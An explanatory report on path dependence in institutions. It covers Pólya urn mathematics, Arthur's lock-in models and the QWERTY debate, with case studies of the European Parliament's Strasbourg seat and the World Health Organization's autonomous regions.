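# Path dependence in early institutional design: how first commitments narrow later choices

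## What path dependence means and how to recognise it

In July 1952 the foreign ministers of six European states could not agree on a seat for the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the European Union. They put its executive in Luxembourg provisionally and its assembly in Strasbourg, where the Council of Europe lent it a chamber. The assembly became the European Parliament, which still holds its main sessions in Strasbourg while its committees meet in Brussels. According to the European Parliament's *Why does Parliament move between Brussels and Strasbourg?*, any change would now need the consent of every member government and ratification by every national parliament.

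Social scientists use the term path dependence for cases like this, in which earlier steps make further steps in the same direction more likely and a change of direction harder. Economists developed the idea in the 1980s to explain how one technology displaces its rivals (the QWERTY keyboard is the standard example, though a disputed one). The economic historian Douglass North applied it to institutions in 1990, and the political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is even more prone to it than markets are. Pierson's paper remains the usual starting point. The idea has since become so popular that Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, think researchers diagnose it much more often than it occurs.

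An institution is a set of rules, and the bodies that apply them, that structures how people or states deal with one another. A constitution is an institution, and so is a treaty together with its secretariat. North defines institutions more narrowly as the "rules of the game in a society", which leaves out the bodies. An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive relative to its rivals the more it has been used, as a file format does with each new user. The switching cost is everything lost or spent in moving from an existing arrangement to another, including what it takes to get people to agree to the move.

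A critical juncture is a short period in which several outcomes are open and the choice made has lasting effects. It is easy to confuse with path dependence, but Pierson insists on separating the moment of choice from path dependence, which explains why the choice continues to have effects. He adds that a juncture need not look important, because a small event at the right time can have as much effect as a war. Sequencing is the order in which steps are taken, when a different order could have led to a different result.

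Lock-in is a state in which alternatives that were once open have become very unlikely. (Some writers on AI use the term for a fall in uncertainty about the future.) It is a matter of degree. Pierson says that a permanently frozen social landscape is not credible and that he isn't claiming one. Change continues within limits until something wears away whatever was holding the arrangement in place.

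### The broad sense and the narrow one

"Path dependence" has a loose meaning and a strict one, and authors often don't say which they intend. In the loose sense, which Pierson quotes from the historian William Sewell, a process is path dependent if its earlier events "will affect the possible outcomes" of later ones. This is hard to dispute, and Pierson finds that it often amounts to little more than saying that history matters.

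It does have some content, though. He borrows an example from the sociologist Andrew Abbott, in which a group that has organised 40 per cent of its potential members is in a very different position if the figure used to be 10 per cent than if it used to be 100. You cannot interpret the current figure without knowing how the group reached it. But nothing in the example makes the path hard to leave. An early step may even matter because it provokes a reaction in the opposite direction.

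The political scientist Margaret Levi, whom Pierson also quotes, gives the strict reading. She argues that path dependence has to mean that once a country has started down a track, "the costs of reversal are very high". She prefers the image of a tree to that of a path. A climber can turn round or climb to another branch, and must do so if her own branch dies, but she tends to follow the branch she started on.

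From here on, this report uses path dependence in the narrow sense, and explicitly requires that reversal become harder over time. Levi's sentence describes reversal only as hard, but Pierson's explanation of it describes a growing difficulty, because each step raises the benefits of the current course relative to what people gave up. Suppose the founders of a state write a constitution that only a three-quarters vote can amend. The amendment rule makes change difficult from the first day, but change may be no more difficult fifty years later. That constitution is entrenched, but it is path dependent only if what people have built around it in the meantime has made it harder to change.

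Rixen and Viola would narrow the term further by requiring that the reinforcement come from within the process. By their definition, an institution that survives because an outside power supports it is stable but not path dependent. The distinction is useful because outside support can end suddenly. The definition used here allows reinforcement from either source, so the source has to be checked in each case.

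### An urn with two balls

The standard illustration of path dependence is a game of chance that George Pólya devised in the 1920s, partly to model how infectious disease spreads. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. A player draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The chance of drawing red is always the current share of red balls, so past draws affect the next one only through the urn's contents.

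The first ball drawn has a 1/2 chance of being red. If it is, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the chance of a second red is 2/3. The chance of drawing two reds is therefore 1/3, and the same is true of two blacks. The remaining 1/3 is the chance of drawing one of each. After two draws, then, the urn is equally likely to hold three reds and one black, two of each, or one red and three blacks.

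The pattern holds for any number of draws. After *n* draws, any particular sequence containing *k* reds has probability *k*!(*n*−*k*)!/(*n*+1)!, and there are *n*!/(*k*!(*n*−*k*)!) such sequences. The product is 1/(*n*+1) whatever *k* is, so every possible composition is equally likely at every stage. In the long run the share of red settles to a fixed value. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the theorem that, starting from one ball of each colour, this value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. At the outset, a final share near 3 per cent red is as likely as one near 50 or 97. If the game were played a hundred times, the share of red would probably settle at a different value each time.

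Now suppose the first four draws all come up red, as happens in one run out of five. The urn then holds five reds and one black, and by the same theorem the chance that red ends up in the minority is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, so four draws have nearly settled a contest that began even. If the same four reds had come when the urn already held 100 balls of each colour, red would still have had about a 39 per cent chance of finishing in the minority.

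Adding one extra red ball to the urn by hand also shows this. The effect is easy to calculate because the expected final share of red equals the current share.

| Balls in the urn | Share of red | Share after one extra red | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 50% | 66.7% | about 17 |
| 10 red, 10 black | 50% | 52.4% | 2.4 |
| 100 red, 100 black | 50% | 50.25% | 0.25 |

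The same intervention has nearly seventy times as much effect at the start as it does once there are 100 balls of each colour, and this difference is the core of the argument for paying attention to founding moments.

The outcome also depends heavily on the replacement rule. In the plain urn, black never disappears. An urn that settles at 60 per cent red still yields black four times in ten, so it isn't really locked in to red. If the chance of drawing a colour grows faster than the number of balls of that colour, say with the square of that number, one colour is eventually drawn every time. If the chance grows more slowly, say with the square root, the shares return to equality and the effect of early accidents disappears. Both results appear in *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014).

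In another variant, described by Pemantle, each draw adds 1,000 balls of the colour drawn and one ball of the other colour. The share of red then ends at exactly one half, every time. The single ball is enough to undo any early lead, although with these numbers it works so slowly that no real process would last long enough to show it. Knowing that "success breeds success" is therefore not enough to tell how long a head start lasts. One also has to know how strong the reinforcement is and whether the losing side gains anything too.

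### Arthur's four properties

The economist W. Brian Arthur did the most to turn this kind of mathematics into a claim about society. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody has a preference at first, but the benefit of choosing a side rises steeply as more drivers use it. After some initial disorder, one side gets ahead and everyone ends up driving on it.

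He identifies four properties of such processes. The first is unpredictability, since even someone who knew every driver's preferences could not predict which side would win. The second is inflexibility, since small inducements to individual drivers have no effect once a side has won. The third is what economists call non-ergodicity, which means that early accidents do not cancel out. A dog running into the road on the first morning may permanently settle which side people drive on, whereas in an ordinary market the effects of a thousand such incidents would average out to nothing. The fourth is possible inefficiency, since the winning side may not be the better one for the island as a whole.

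Path dependence can lead to inefficiency, but inefficiency is not part of its definition, so an old institution may work well without having been inevitable. The urn can illustrate only the other three properties, since no colour is better than another.

Lock-in became the best-known result in the field through Arthur's (1989) *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, which models firms choosing between technologies A and B. Half the firms naturally prefer A and half prefer B, they arrive in random order, and each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next. Suppose a firm's natural preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adopter adds 1. While neither technology leads by more than ten adopters, every firm chooses the one it prefers, and the lead rises and falls at random. Once A leads by more than ten, even firms that prefer B do better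 by choosing A, so every later firm adopts A and the market is locked in.

### Where the urn misleads

The urn is a poor guide to sequencing, though people often use it to teach path dependence. Pemantle shows that the probability of a series of draws depends only on how many reds it contains. Red, red, black is as likely as black, red, red, and both leave the urn with the same contents. The urn shows why an early push has more effect than a late one, but it cannot show how the same events in a different order produce a different result. This happens in Arthur's model, where the order of arrivals decides which technology wins.

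A larger problem with the urn model is that it leaves out people, who can anticipate, bargain and regret. The political scientist Kathleen Thelen, whom Rixen and Viola discuss, objects that path dependence on this pattern is "both too contingent and too deterministic", because it gives accidents too much weight at the start and then treats stability as automatic. In real institutions, people usually have to work to keep an arrangement going, often while others work against it. The firms in Arthur's model do compare payoffs, but he assumes they don't act strategically, so none can wait, form an alliance or buy off a rival.

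The urn model also leaves out power, which Pierson treats as a separate source of path dependence that Arthur and North did not describe. A group that gains authority can use it to rewrite the rules in its favour and so gain more authority. A small initial advantage may grow into a large one even if the arrangement becomes no more useful to anyone else.

The urn's replacement rule is fixed, but governments can change the rules that hold an arrangement in place. Pierson gives the example of Britain's shift to metric measures, where the state coordinated a change that individuals acting separately could hardly have managed. He plays the example down because the cost of switching was fairly low and the main difficulty was getting everyone to move together. Still, it shows a real limit of the analogy, since a legislature with enough votes may be able to quickly end an arrangement that no individual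 can leave.

### What a claim of path dependence has to show

The European Parliament met in Strasbourg again in November 2026 (European Parliament Research, *Plenary round-up*, 2026). The arrangement has lasted seventy-four years, but persistence alone does not prove path dependence. An arrangement can last because it still suits everyone, or because the same strong party still wants it each year. Demonstrating path dependence requires evidence that a real alternative existed, that conditions did not simply dictate the early choice, and that the cost of switching then rose.

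The alternative to Strasbourg is easy to document. Agence Europe's *The Capital of Europe is a headless chicken* reports that the ministers of 1952 all agreed on Brussels except Belgium's own foreign minister, Paul van Zeeland, who held out for Liège. The deadlock ended only when Luxembourg's Joseph Bech offered his capital as a provisional seat, and, in the words of CVCE's *The question of the seat of the institutions*, "provisional" became "definitive".

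The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks conditions did not dictate the choice. His *Why is the European Parliament in Strasbourg?* cites the memoirs of Jean Monnet, the Community's first president, according to which van Zeeland refused Brussels for electoral reasons. Van Parijs traces these reasons to the bitter quarrel over the return of King Leopold III, which had left the governing party exposed around Liège. They had nothing to do with coal, steel or the needs of a parliament, so a calmer year in Belgian politics could plausibly have produced a different answer. But this applies only to the choice between Luxembourg and Brussels. Once the executive was going to Luxembourg, which had no suitable hall, Strasbourg was close to the only practical place for the assembly. Nobody can test the further claim that choosing Brussels in 1952 would have spared Europe the whole arrangement.

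Moving the European Parliament from Strasbourg to Brussels did become harder, though not because of money. The European Court of Auditors' *Analysis of potential savings to the EU budget* (2014) estimated that the move would save 114 million euros a year. It would also bring a one-off gain of 616 million if the empty buildings were reused or sold, or a one-off cost of 40 million if they were not. In 2013, members of the Parliament voted by 483 to 141 for the right to decide on their own seat, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for a treaty change to allow Parliament to decide*.

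Agreement on the seats has become harder to reach. As late as 1965, the governments described the seats as temporary, according to CVCE's *Seat of the European Parliament*. They fixed them by unanimous decision in 1992 and wrote them into the treaty in 1997. A question that six governments could once settle now needs the consent of 27 and their parliaments.

That makes Strasbourg path dependent in the sense used here, although the Parliament's day-to-day work drew it towards Brussels. The Commission and the Council worked there, and Van Parijs estimates that about two thirds of the Parliament's activity now takes place there. The sessions stay in Strasbourg because of a treaty clause and the governments that can block its repeal. Rixen and Viola require the reinforcement to come from within the institution, so they could reasonably deny that this is path dependence.

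## The view that early choices entrench themselves

Historical institutionalists are political scientists who explain an institution by the sequence of events that produced it. They argue that institutions tend to last, and that even powerful founders who know what they want may create one that neither they nor their successors can control a generation later. Pierson worked out much of the theory for the European Community in *The Path to European Integration* (1994) and extended it to politics in general in 2000.

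### Four sources of increasing returns

Arthur traced increasing returns in technology to set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations, and North argued that institutions have all four.

A new political party needs candidates, local branches and money before it can win a seat. Established parties built these up long ago and still have them, so a politician with a new cause usually does better to take it to one of those parties. Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan concluded in 1967 that western Europe's party systems still largely followed the divisions of the 1920s.

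Learning makes people better at working within the rules they know. In North's example, if a society's institutions reward piracy, people will invest in becoming good pirates, and a later government that would prefer merchants inherits a population with the wrong skills.

Coordination effects arise when an arrangement is more valuable because other people use it or because it fits the arrangements around it. German firms can afford to train apprentices partly because industry-wide wage agreements make it hard for rivals to lure them away with higher pay. A country that copied the apprenticeships without the wage agreements would benefit less. North thought that interlocking institutions produce "massive increasing returns", and Pierson agrees that path dependence is often stronger in a set of linked institutions than in any single one.

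Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. A voter who prefers a small party but expects it to lose may choose a larger one to avoid wasting her vote. If enough voters do the same, the small party loses.

Past investment in an institution matters because it still yields benefits, while a rival institution would need a large new investment before it yielded any. Early choices can therefore entrench themselves even if people follow economists' advice to ignore sunk costs, meaning money that nobody can recover. Pierson used the term "sunk costs" freely in 1994, but by 2000 he thought it unfortunate.

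### Why politics may be more prone to lock-in than markets

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that avoidable mistakes of this kind should be rare. If people can see that an option will be better in the long run, investors can profit by funding it through early losses, and patents help them keep the gains. Pierson leaves the argument about technology to economists. But nobody can patent a constitution or raise venture capital to build a better parliament, and a badly run ministry doesn't lose its customers to a competitor. He adds four reasons to expect increasing returns especially in politics.

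One reason early choices entrench themselves is that political action is mostly collective. Someone with a bad employer can look for another job alone, but someone who wants a different law needs many others to want it at the same time. A group that comes second may also gain nothing, as the Mensheviks found in 1917. People therefore put their effort where they expect others to put theirs, which favours organisations that already exist.

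The best evidence Pierson offers for this is Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations. She found 58 that had at some time enrolled more than 1 per cent of the population, or half that for groups open to only one sex. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that threshold for at least five decades, but only ten were still above it at the end of the 1990s. Skocpol counted only groups that had grown large, so her figures cannot show how many early groups never did.

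Many political institutions also bind people who never agreed to them. A customer can leave a shop, but a worker who dislikes the pension law must still pay her contributions. Over the years she plans her retirement around the law and officials build careers administering it, so both gain reasons to defend it. Pierson counts ordinary policies as well as constitutions among these institutions, although legislatures can change policies more easily.

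People who hold authority can use it to gain more power, and in time they may face no open opposition. John Gaventa studied this in an Appalachian mining valley, where people who had repeatedly lost to a dominant company stopped challenging it. His work suggests that the whole theory is hard to test. Members who don't oppose an institution may be content or may have given up after losing, and an observer can tell which only from the record of earlier fights.

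Finally, politics is opaque. A firm can judge its performance by its prices and profits, but voters have no such measure, and a decision's effects may take years to appear. Most people take part in politics only occasionally and tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe, so a wrong idea about why a policy failed can last as long as the policy. Pierson doesn't deny that people learn from political mistakes, but he thinks such learning can't be relied on.

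These are good reasons to expect path dependence in politics, but Pierson does not estimate how many institutions become harder to change with age, or how much harder they become.

### How governments lose control of what they create

In a 1994 paper, Pierson disagrees with scholars who saw the European Community as a tool of its member governments. He accepts that governments are the strongest players at any single negotiation and look after their own interests, but he thinks they lose control in the years between negotiations.

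Politicians facing re-election care most about the near future. In 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, declined to spend political capital on Social Security's long-term finances, which he called "some other guy's problem". Founders can be just as short-sighted. According to the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, Henry Clay and his allies introduced the committee system of the US Congress to win their immediate battles and could hardly have anticipated its lasting effects.

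Founders who look ahead may still guess wrong. The designers of the Canadian federation wanted a strong central government, partly because they had watched the American Civil War. They left the provinces tasks that seemed trivial at the time but became very important once governments took on social policy and economic management. Canada is now less centralised than the United States.

Governments' preferences also change, most often because a different party wins an election. The new government inherits its predecessors' commitments, and in the European Community it could not discard the ones it disliked.

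People adapt to rules, which makes the rules harder to abandon. After the Second World War, American housing and transport policy encouraged millions of people to arrange their homes and jobs around suburbs. Decades later, those suburbs limited what governments could do about energy use and school desegregation. Pierson thought the same process had made leaving the European Community "virtually unthinkable" for its members. Britain left in 2020, so he overstated the point for at least one member.

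The political scientist Lisa Martin, whom Pierson quotes, gives the best reply to this argument. She argues that governments that rarely overrule their officials may still control them tightly, because officials avoid decisions they expect to be overruled. Pierson answers that the threat works only if governments can carry it out. A committee of the US Congress can rein in a wayward agency with a simple majority, whereas European governments needed unanimity to take back powers they had given away by treaty.

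### Why rules that are hard to adopt are hard to repeal

Suppose a group of governments can make or change a rule only by unanimous consent. A single government can block the rule's adoption, but it can also block any change once the rule is in force. A government that comes to regret the rule must therefore persuade every partner to change it, including any for whose sake the others accepted it.

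A rule can become much harder to change as the number of veto players grows, meaning the people, bodies or states whose consent is required. As an illustration, suppose that each veto player agrees to a proposed change with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The chance that six of them all agree is 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With 27, it falls to 0.9²⁷, or about 6 per cent. For 27 to have an even chance of all agreeing, each would have to agree with a probability of about 0.975.

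The effect depends on the unanimity requirement, not just the number of voters. If a simple majority were enough, the same proposal would pass 98 per cent of the time with six voters and almost always with 27. An organisation that admits new members while keeping unanimity therefore makes its old rules harder to change, even if support for those rules has not grown.

Real governments bargain, compensate one another and follow their allies, so their decisions aren't independent. If all 27 always made the same decision, the chance of agreement would stay at 90 per cent. Reformers can also try again. Ten independent attempts at 6 per cent each would give them about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but a government with a lasting reason to refuse will probably refuse every time.

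### Founders who give up control on purpose

The political scientist Terry Moe argues that founders sometimes give up control on purpose, rather than losing it by accident or as a side effect as in the cases so far. A party in office knows that its opponents may soon replace it and would then direct any agency that answers to the government. The founders can prevent this by, for instance, giving the agency's head a fixed term or writing the agency's procedures into law, but these devices also restrain the founders. In many cases, Moe writes in a passage that Pierson quotes, "they purposely create structures that even they cannot control". The agency may work less well as a result, but the founders accept this to keep it out of their opponents' control.

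G. John Ikenberry applies similar reasoning to states in *After Victory* (2001). A country that has just won a major war has more power than it can expect to keep. It can dominate the other states, withdraw, or accept limits on its own conduct by joining institutions that give weaker states a voice and some protection against being dominated or abandoned. In return, the weaker states accept an order that suits the leading state and may continue to do so after its lead has shrunk. Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and finds that this bargain went furthest after 1945, among democracies whose open politics made their promises easier to believe.

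His argument depends on increasing returns making the institutions costly to leave. Otherwise, the leading state would be giving up freedom of action now for an order that others could abandon as soon as that state weakened. Leaving must also be costly for the leading state, or the weaker states have little reason to trust its restraint.

### The World Health Organization and its regions

The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, has six regional organisations. In each, a committee of governments chooses a director, who runs most of WHO's work in the region's countries. According to Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, no other UN agency gives its regions so much independence. Outside evaluators have complained for decades that the regional offices absorb scarce money and don't work with headquarters or one another.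 Hanrieder traces the regions' independence to a bargain with a body that predated WHO.

The Pan American Sanitary Bureau had been the health agency of most countries in the Americas since 1902. When 51 delegations met in New York in the summer of 1946 to found WHO, 20 of them represented members of the bureau. Britain, France, Norway and the Soviet Union wanted a fairly centralised organisation. Most of the bureau's members wanted strong regional offices, and the United States suggested an autonomous bureau in the Americas with dependent offices everywhere else.

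A sub-committee of sixteen met at noon on 2 July to discuss whether to merge the regional bureau into WHO. According to the UN Economic and Social Council's *Summary Record of Harmonizing Sub-Committee* (1946), the Yugoslav delegate warned that an autonomous bureau would greatly weaken the new organisation. Peru's delegate said that the conference had no authority to dissolve a body it had not created, and that the American countries were asking only for five years to complete the merger. The American delegate would not support immediate absorption, and Norway's delegate worried that the regions would show too little initiative. By half past one they had agreed unanimously that the bureau "should in due course be integrated". WHO's constitution included the phrase "in due course" but set no date.

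Delay then helped the bureau. WHO needed 26 ratifications before it could begin work, and these took nearly two years to collect. Until then it had only a small interim commission. Hanrieder describes how the bureau's new director, Fred Soper, used the time to raise money so that the bureau would be too big to absorb. The bureau also advised its members not to ratify until it had reached a settlement with WHO. By the end of April 1948 only two of them, Haiti and Mexico, had ratified.

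Under the agreement that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Pan American Sanitary Organization signed on 24 May 1949, the existing Pan American bodies became WHO's regional committee and regional office for the Western Hemisphere. They kept their names "in deference to tradition" and could run their own health programmes, provided these were compatible with WHO's and separately financed. The agreement set no deadline for full integration. More than seventy years later, the Pan American organization, now the Pan American Health Organization, still has its own constitution and legal personality.

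WHO's founders wrote into its constitution that the global Executive Board would appoint the directors of the other five regions in agreement with the regional committees. Instead, Hanrieder reports, the regions copied the Americas, chose their own directors and sent the names to the board, which confirmed them. The directors also drew up the regional budgets, so governments in need of help went to them first. In 1950 pressure from the regional offices led to a 20 per cent increase in their funds, which gave the governments that received the money a reason to defend the system.

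New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 proposed giving the centre more say in choosing regional directors. The regional committees mostly rejected the idea, and the board eventually resolved to keep the matter "under study". Hanrieder gives these defeats little weight, since none of the three countries was among WHO's most powerful members.

Halfdan Mahler, director-general from 1973 to 1988, did more than anyone else to strengthen the regions, though this was not his aim. He wanted poor countries to shift money from expensive hospitals to basic care in communities, and he could reach those countries only through the regional offices. To win their support, he let the regional directors allocate their share of the budget freely and appoint nearly all their own staff, and he said openly that this was risky. Few countries carried out the reforms. In 1987 he told the member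 states that they too often treated decentralisation as "a blank cheque for pocket money". The United States, WHO's largest contributor, and Guyana then proposed that the director-general should nominate the regional directors, but the board could not agree on that either.

Gro Harlem Brundtland made the most determined attempt to centralize the World Health Organization after she became director-general in 1998. Within months she moved about 750 of some 1,200 headquarters staff to new posts, and she tried to replace the separate regional budgets with a single one. The regional offices hardly cooperated, and the African region's budget stayed much as it was. In 2010 a later director-general, Margaret Chan, let the regional directors appoint the most senior professional staff as well.

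Hanrieder argues that the regional structure survived through what she calls power-driven path dependence, rather than by becoming more useful to everybody, as a technology does in Arthur's model. In her account, each director-general arrived with promises to keep and needed the regions' help to keep them. The regional directors could wait, so reformers gave them more authority in exchange for cooperation, which strengthened the regions' position when the next reformer came.

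Hanrieder's argument is convincing for the Americas. The alternatives are on record, and American power cannot explain the outcome, because Washington had told its delegates to ensure WHO's supremacy in matters of worldwide concern. Her argument is weaker for the other five regions. Egypt also wanted to keep a regional bureau of its own, and in 1948 members outvoted the United States, Canada, Australia and others who wanted to postpone setting up the regions. Many governments evidently wanted regional offices for their own reasons, and might have made them strong without a Pan American example to copy. Hanrieder also calls WHO an extreme case, so it shows what the process can do but not how often it happens.

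She adds that no group of major powers had ever threatened to leave WHO to force a change in its structure. The United States has since left, but for other reasons. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of the COVID-19 pandemic, its failure to adopt urgent reforms and political influence by member states. Because PAHO is legally separate from WHO, American delegates could still attend its governing council in September 2026, where they opposed admitting two non-governmental groups (Samantaroy, *PAHO's Annual Meeting Opens Amid Political Tension*, 2026).

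The United States, which provides half of all member contributions to PAHO, was also withholding its dues and owed nearly 135 million dollars, as Samantaroy reported in *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (2026). The administration had asked Congress to end the funding. PAHO has cut its budget by 17 per cent and expects to cut its posts from 1,042 to about 869. Its autonomy has kept it out of WHO's control since 1949 but gives it no way to make its largest contributor pay.

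## The view that power and interests matter more than founding choices

The United States can put pressure on the Pan American Health Organization because it provides half of the members' money, regardless of what governments agreed in 1949. Sceptics of path dependence think most institutional history works this way. In their view, an old arrangement survives because people who could change it still prefer it, or because no alternative is worth the effort of switching. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis did the most to make this view known, in a long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard layout.

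### The quarrel over QWERTY

In a short 1985 paper, the economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard a famous example of path dependence. Christopher Latham Sholes and his partners chose the layout partly to stop typewriter keys from jamming, and Remington began selling their machine in the 1870s. Typists learned the layout that offices used, so offices kept buying machines with that layout. As Rixen and Viola summarise David's argument, typists who had mastered one layout would also have to retrain to use another. In 1936 August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that he said was faster and less tiring, but few people adopted it. David repeated a claim from a US Navy experiment that the gains from retraining a typist on Dvorak's layout covered the cost in about ten days. He concluded that the industry had settled on "the wrong system".

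Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence for QWERTY's inferiority. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason*, they described their search for the Navy study, which several libraries did not have. They finally found a copy with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in a Vermont farmhouse.

In the 1944 study, 14 Navy typists spent 83 hours on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent. Another 18 typists had extra training on QWERTY and gained 28 per cent. But the experimenters compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting score and lowered the final one. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the higher starting score alone cut the measured QWERTY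 gain by almost half. They also report that Dvorak, who owned the patent, had run the experiment himself.

A 1956 study for the US General Services Administration reached the opposite result. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, retrained ten government typists on Dvorak's layout, and they needed well over 100 hours to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. Dvorak's supporters accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*. But two smaller studies in the 1970s found similar retraining times. After about 100 hours, one group was 2.6 per cent faster than it had been on QWERTY and the other was still slightly slower.

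Retraining experiments are an odd test of David's argument, however, because they measure how hard it is for people who already know QWERTY to switch, and he would expect switching to be hard. They cannot show what would have happened if Dvorak's layout had come first, or which layout would suit a beginner. Ergonomic studies are better evidence on the question of beginners, and those based on hand and finger movements find differences of only a few percentage points. A large loss from QWERTY therefore looks unlikely, though a small one is possible.

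Liebowitz and Margolis also deny that QWERTY won by accident. In the popular story, it won because Frank McGurrin, supposedly the world's only touch typist, used a Remington to win a contest in Cincinnati in July 1888. But newspapers of the time reported many such contests. Weeks after Cincinnati, McGurrin won in New York with 95.8 words a minute, just ahead of May Orr's 95.2. The next February, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout. These results refute the Cincinnati story, but they also support David's argument, since they suggest that other layouts were good enough to have won.

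David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, answered the critics on logic more than on typing speeds. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not switched if a better keyboard existed. David thought the question circular, because it assumes markets correct their failures and then treats the absence of a correction as proof that nothing failed. The most profitable choice for one firm, given everyone else's habits, may also differ from the choice that would have been best for all of them together. He asked why only his side had to measure the loss from keeping QWERTY, when the sceptics had never shown it was small.

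He also distinguished path dependence from market failure, which requires further argument. Path dependence requires only a real alternative and a choice made for unrelated reasons, so QWERTY is still a plausible example, but the evidence no longer supports using it as an example of market failure.

### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects and is hard to reverse, but nobody has reason to regret it. Their example is a factory whose owners fully consider the long-term effects of a power system before choosing it. In the second degree, people choose as well as they can with what they know and later learn that another option would have been better. The Canadian federation would fit here, since its designers could hardly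 have foreseen the welfare state. The third degree is a mistake that people could have avoided or could still correct, because they know of a better option and have a feasible way to reach it.

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees of path dependence are everywhere. Only the third degree conflicts with economists' usual assumption that people take the gains they know about. They suspect that writers establish one of the milder claims, which readers readily accept, and then write as if they had proved the strong one.

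The argument depends heavily on what counts as "feasible". Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of organising a change in the cost of switching. If every owner of a video recorder would gain from a different format, but coordinating the move would cost more than the gain, they conclude that nothing is wrong. Similarly, moving the European Parliament out of Strasbourg would save money, but if winning France's consent would cost the other governments more than they would save, keeping the seat there is not a mistake by this standard. If every obstacle counts as a legitimate cost, hardly anything that persists can be an error, so David's charge of circularity has some force here too.

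Pierson accepts the standard for policymaking, since a policymaker has little use for an improvement she cannot bring about. But a social scientist who wants to know why two countries took different courses needs an explanation whether or not anyone could have done better, so second-degree cases matter as much as third-degree ones.

In the encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) rework an example of Arthur's to show how the profit motive can prevent correctable mistakes in markets. Technology A is worth 10 units to its first adopter, and technology B is worth only 4. A's value rises by 1 for every ten adopters and B's by 3, so with a hundred earlier adopters, A is worth 20 and B is worth 34. But the first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one adopts B.

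Suppose a firm owns B and can pay people to adopt it. The first adopter needs 6 units to make up the difference, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth. The payments total 63 units, and after that B is worth at least as much as A would be. Once 101 people use B, each is 14 units better off than if everyone had used A, or about 1,400 units in total, so B's owner has good reason to spend the 63. A's owner can also pay people, but has less to gain from winning. Real head starts have disappeared this way. Sony's Betamax video recorders had a lead of about two years over VHS, but a VHS tape could hold a whole film or football game, and home users switched to it.

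Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that their argument is weaker outside markets. They write that people did not choose slavery, or most governments in history, in anything like a market. Subjects who would gain from removing a despot cannot sign an enforceable contract to buy him out, so bad arrangements "might have considerable permanence". But they also cite a legal example in which the first version did not generally prevail. American states adopted similar laws on limited liability companies, but generally did not settle on the earliest version.

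In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) extended his argument about path dependence to institutions. He likened an organisation's information channels and codes to durable capital equipment, because the organisation needs them to function at all. Anyone who thinks that interests also explain political institutions needs to show who would notice a bad arrangement and replace it, as an entrepreneur does in a market.

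### Governments as designers

The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik's theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, explains European integration through the choices of national governments, in three steps. Each government first forms its aims, mainly in response to economic interests at home. Governments then bargain, and those that could most easily do without an agreement get the best terms. Finally, they give common bodies only the authority needed to make one another's promises believable. For instance, if each state fears that the others will cheat on a trade deal, all of them may prefer a court that none of them controls.

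Pierson quotes Moravcsik's view that the European Community's structure suits governments "only insofar as it strengthens, rather than weakens, their control over domestic affairs". A minister can, for example, use a European commitment to overcome opponents at home. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), Moravcsik applied the theory to five rounds of decisions between 1955 and 1991. He argued that governments generally knew what they were agreeing to and renegotiated when they wanted something different. In his view, a rule survives several rounds because the governments able to change it keep choosing it.

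Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal extended this kind of reasoning to international institutions in general in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001). They wanted to explain why institutions differ in who may join, what issues they cover, how much they centralise, who controls decisions and how easily they adapt. Their answer is that states fit these features to the problem in front of them. When members have strong reasons to cheat, the founders should restrict membership. When the future is hard to predict, they should build in flexibility, but less of it if there are many members, since each renegotiation then costs more. (Koremenos later collected data on how long treaties run.)

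Rational designers may even choose rules that are hard to change. Pierson himself gives the example of a monarch whose country would grow faster if he could convince his subjects that he would not seize their wealth. He can do this by giving parliament control over taxes, but only if he cannot easily take it back. His successors may resent the rule, but it was worth having because it was hard to change. A rule that is hard to reverse is therefore poor evidence against deliberate design. Better evidence would be a rule that became harder to reverse over the years in ways its founders had not intended.

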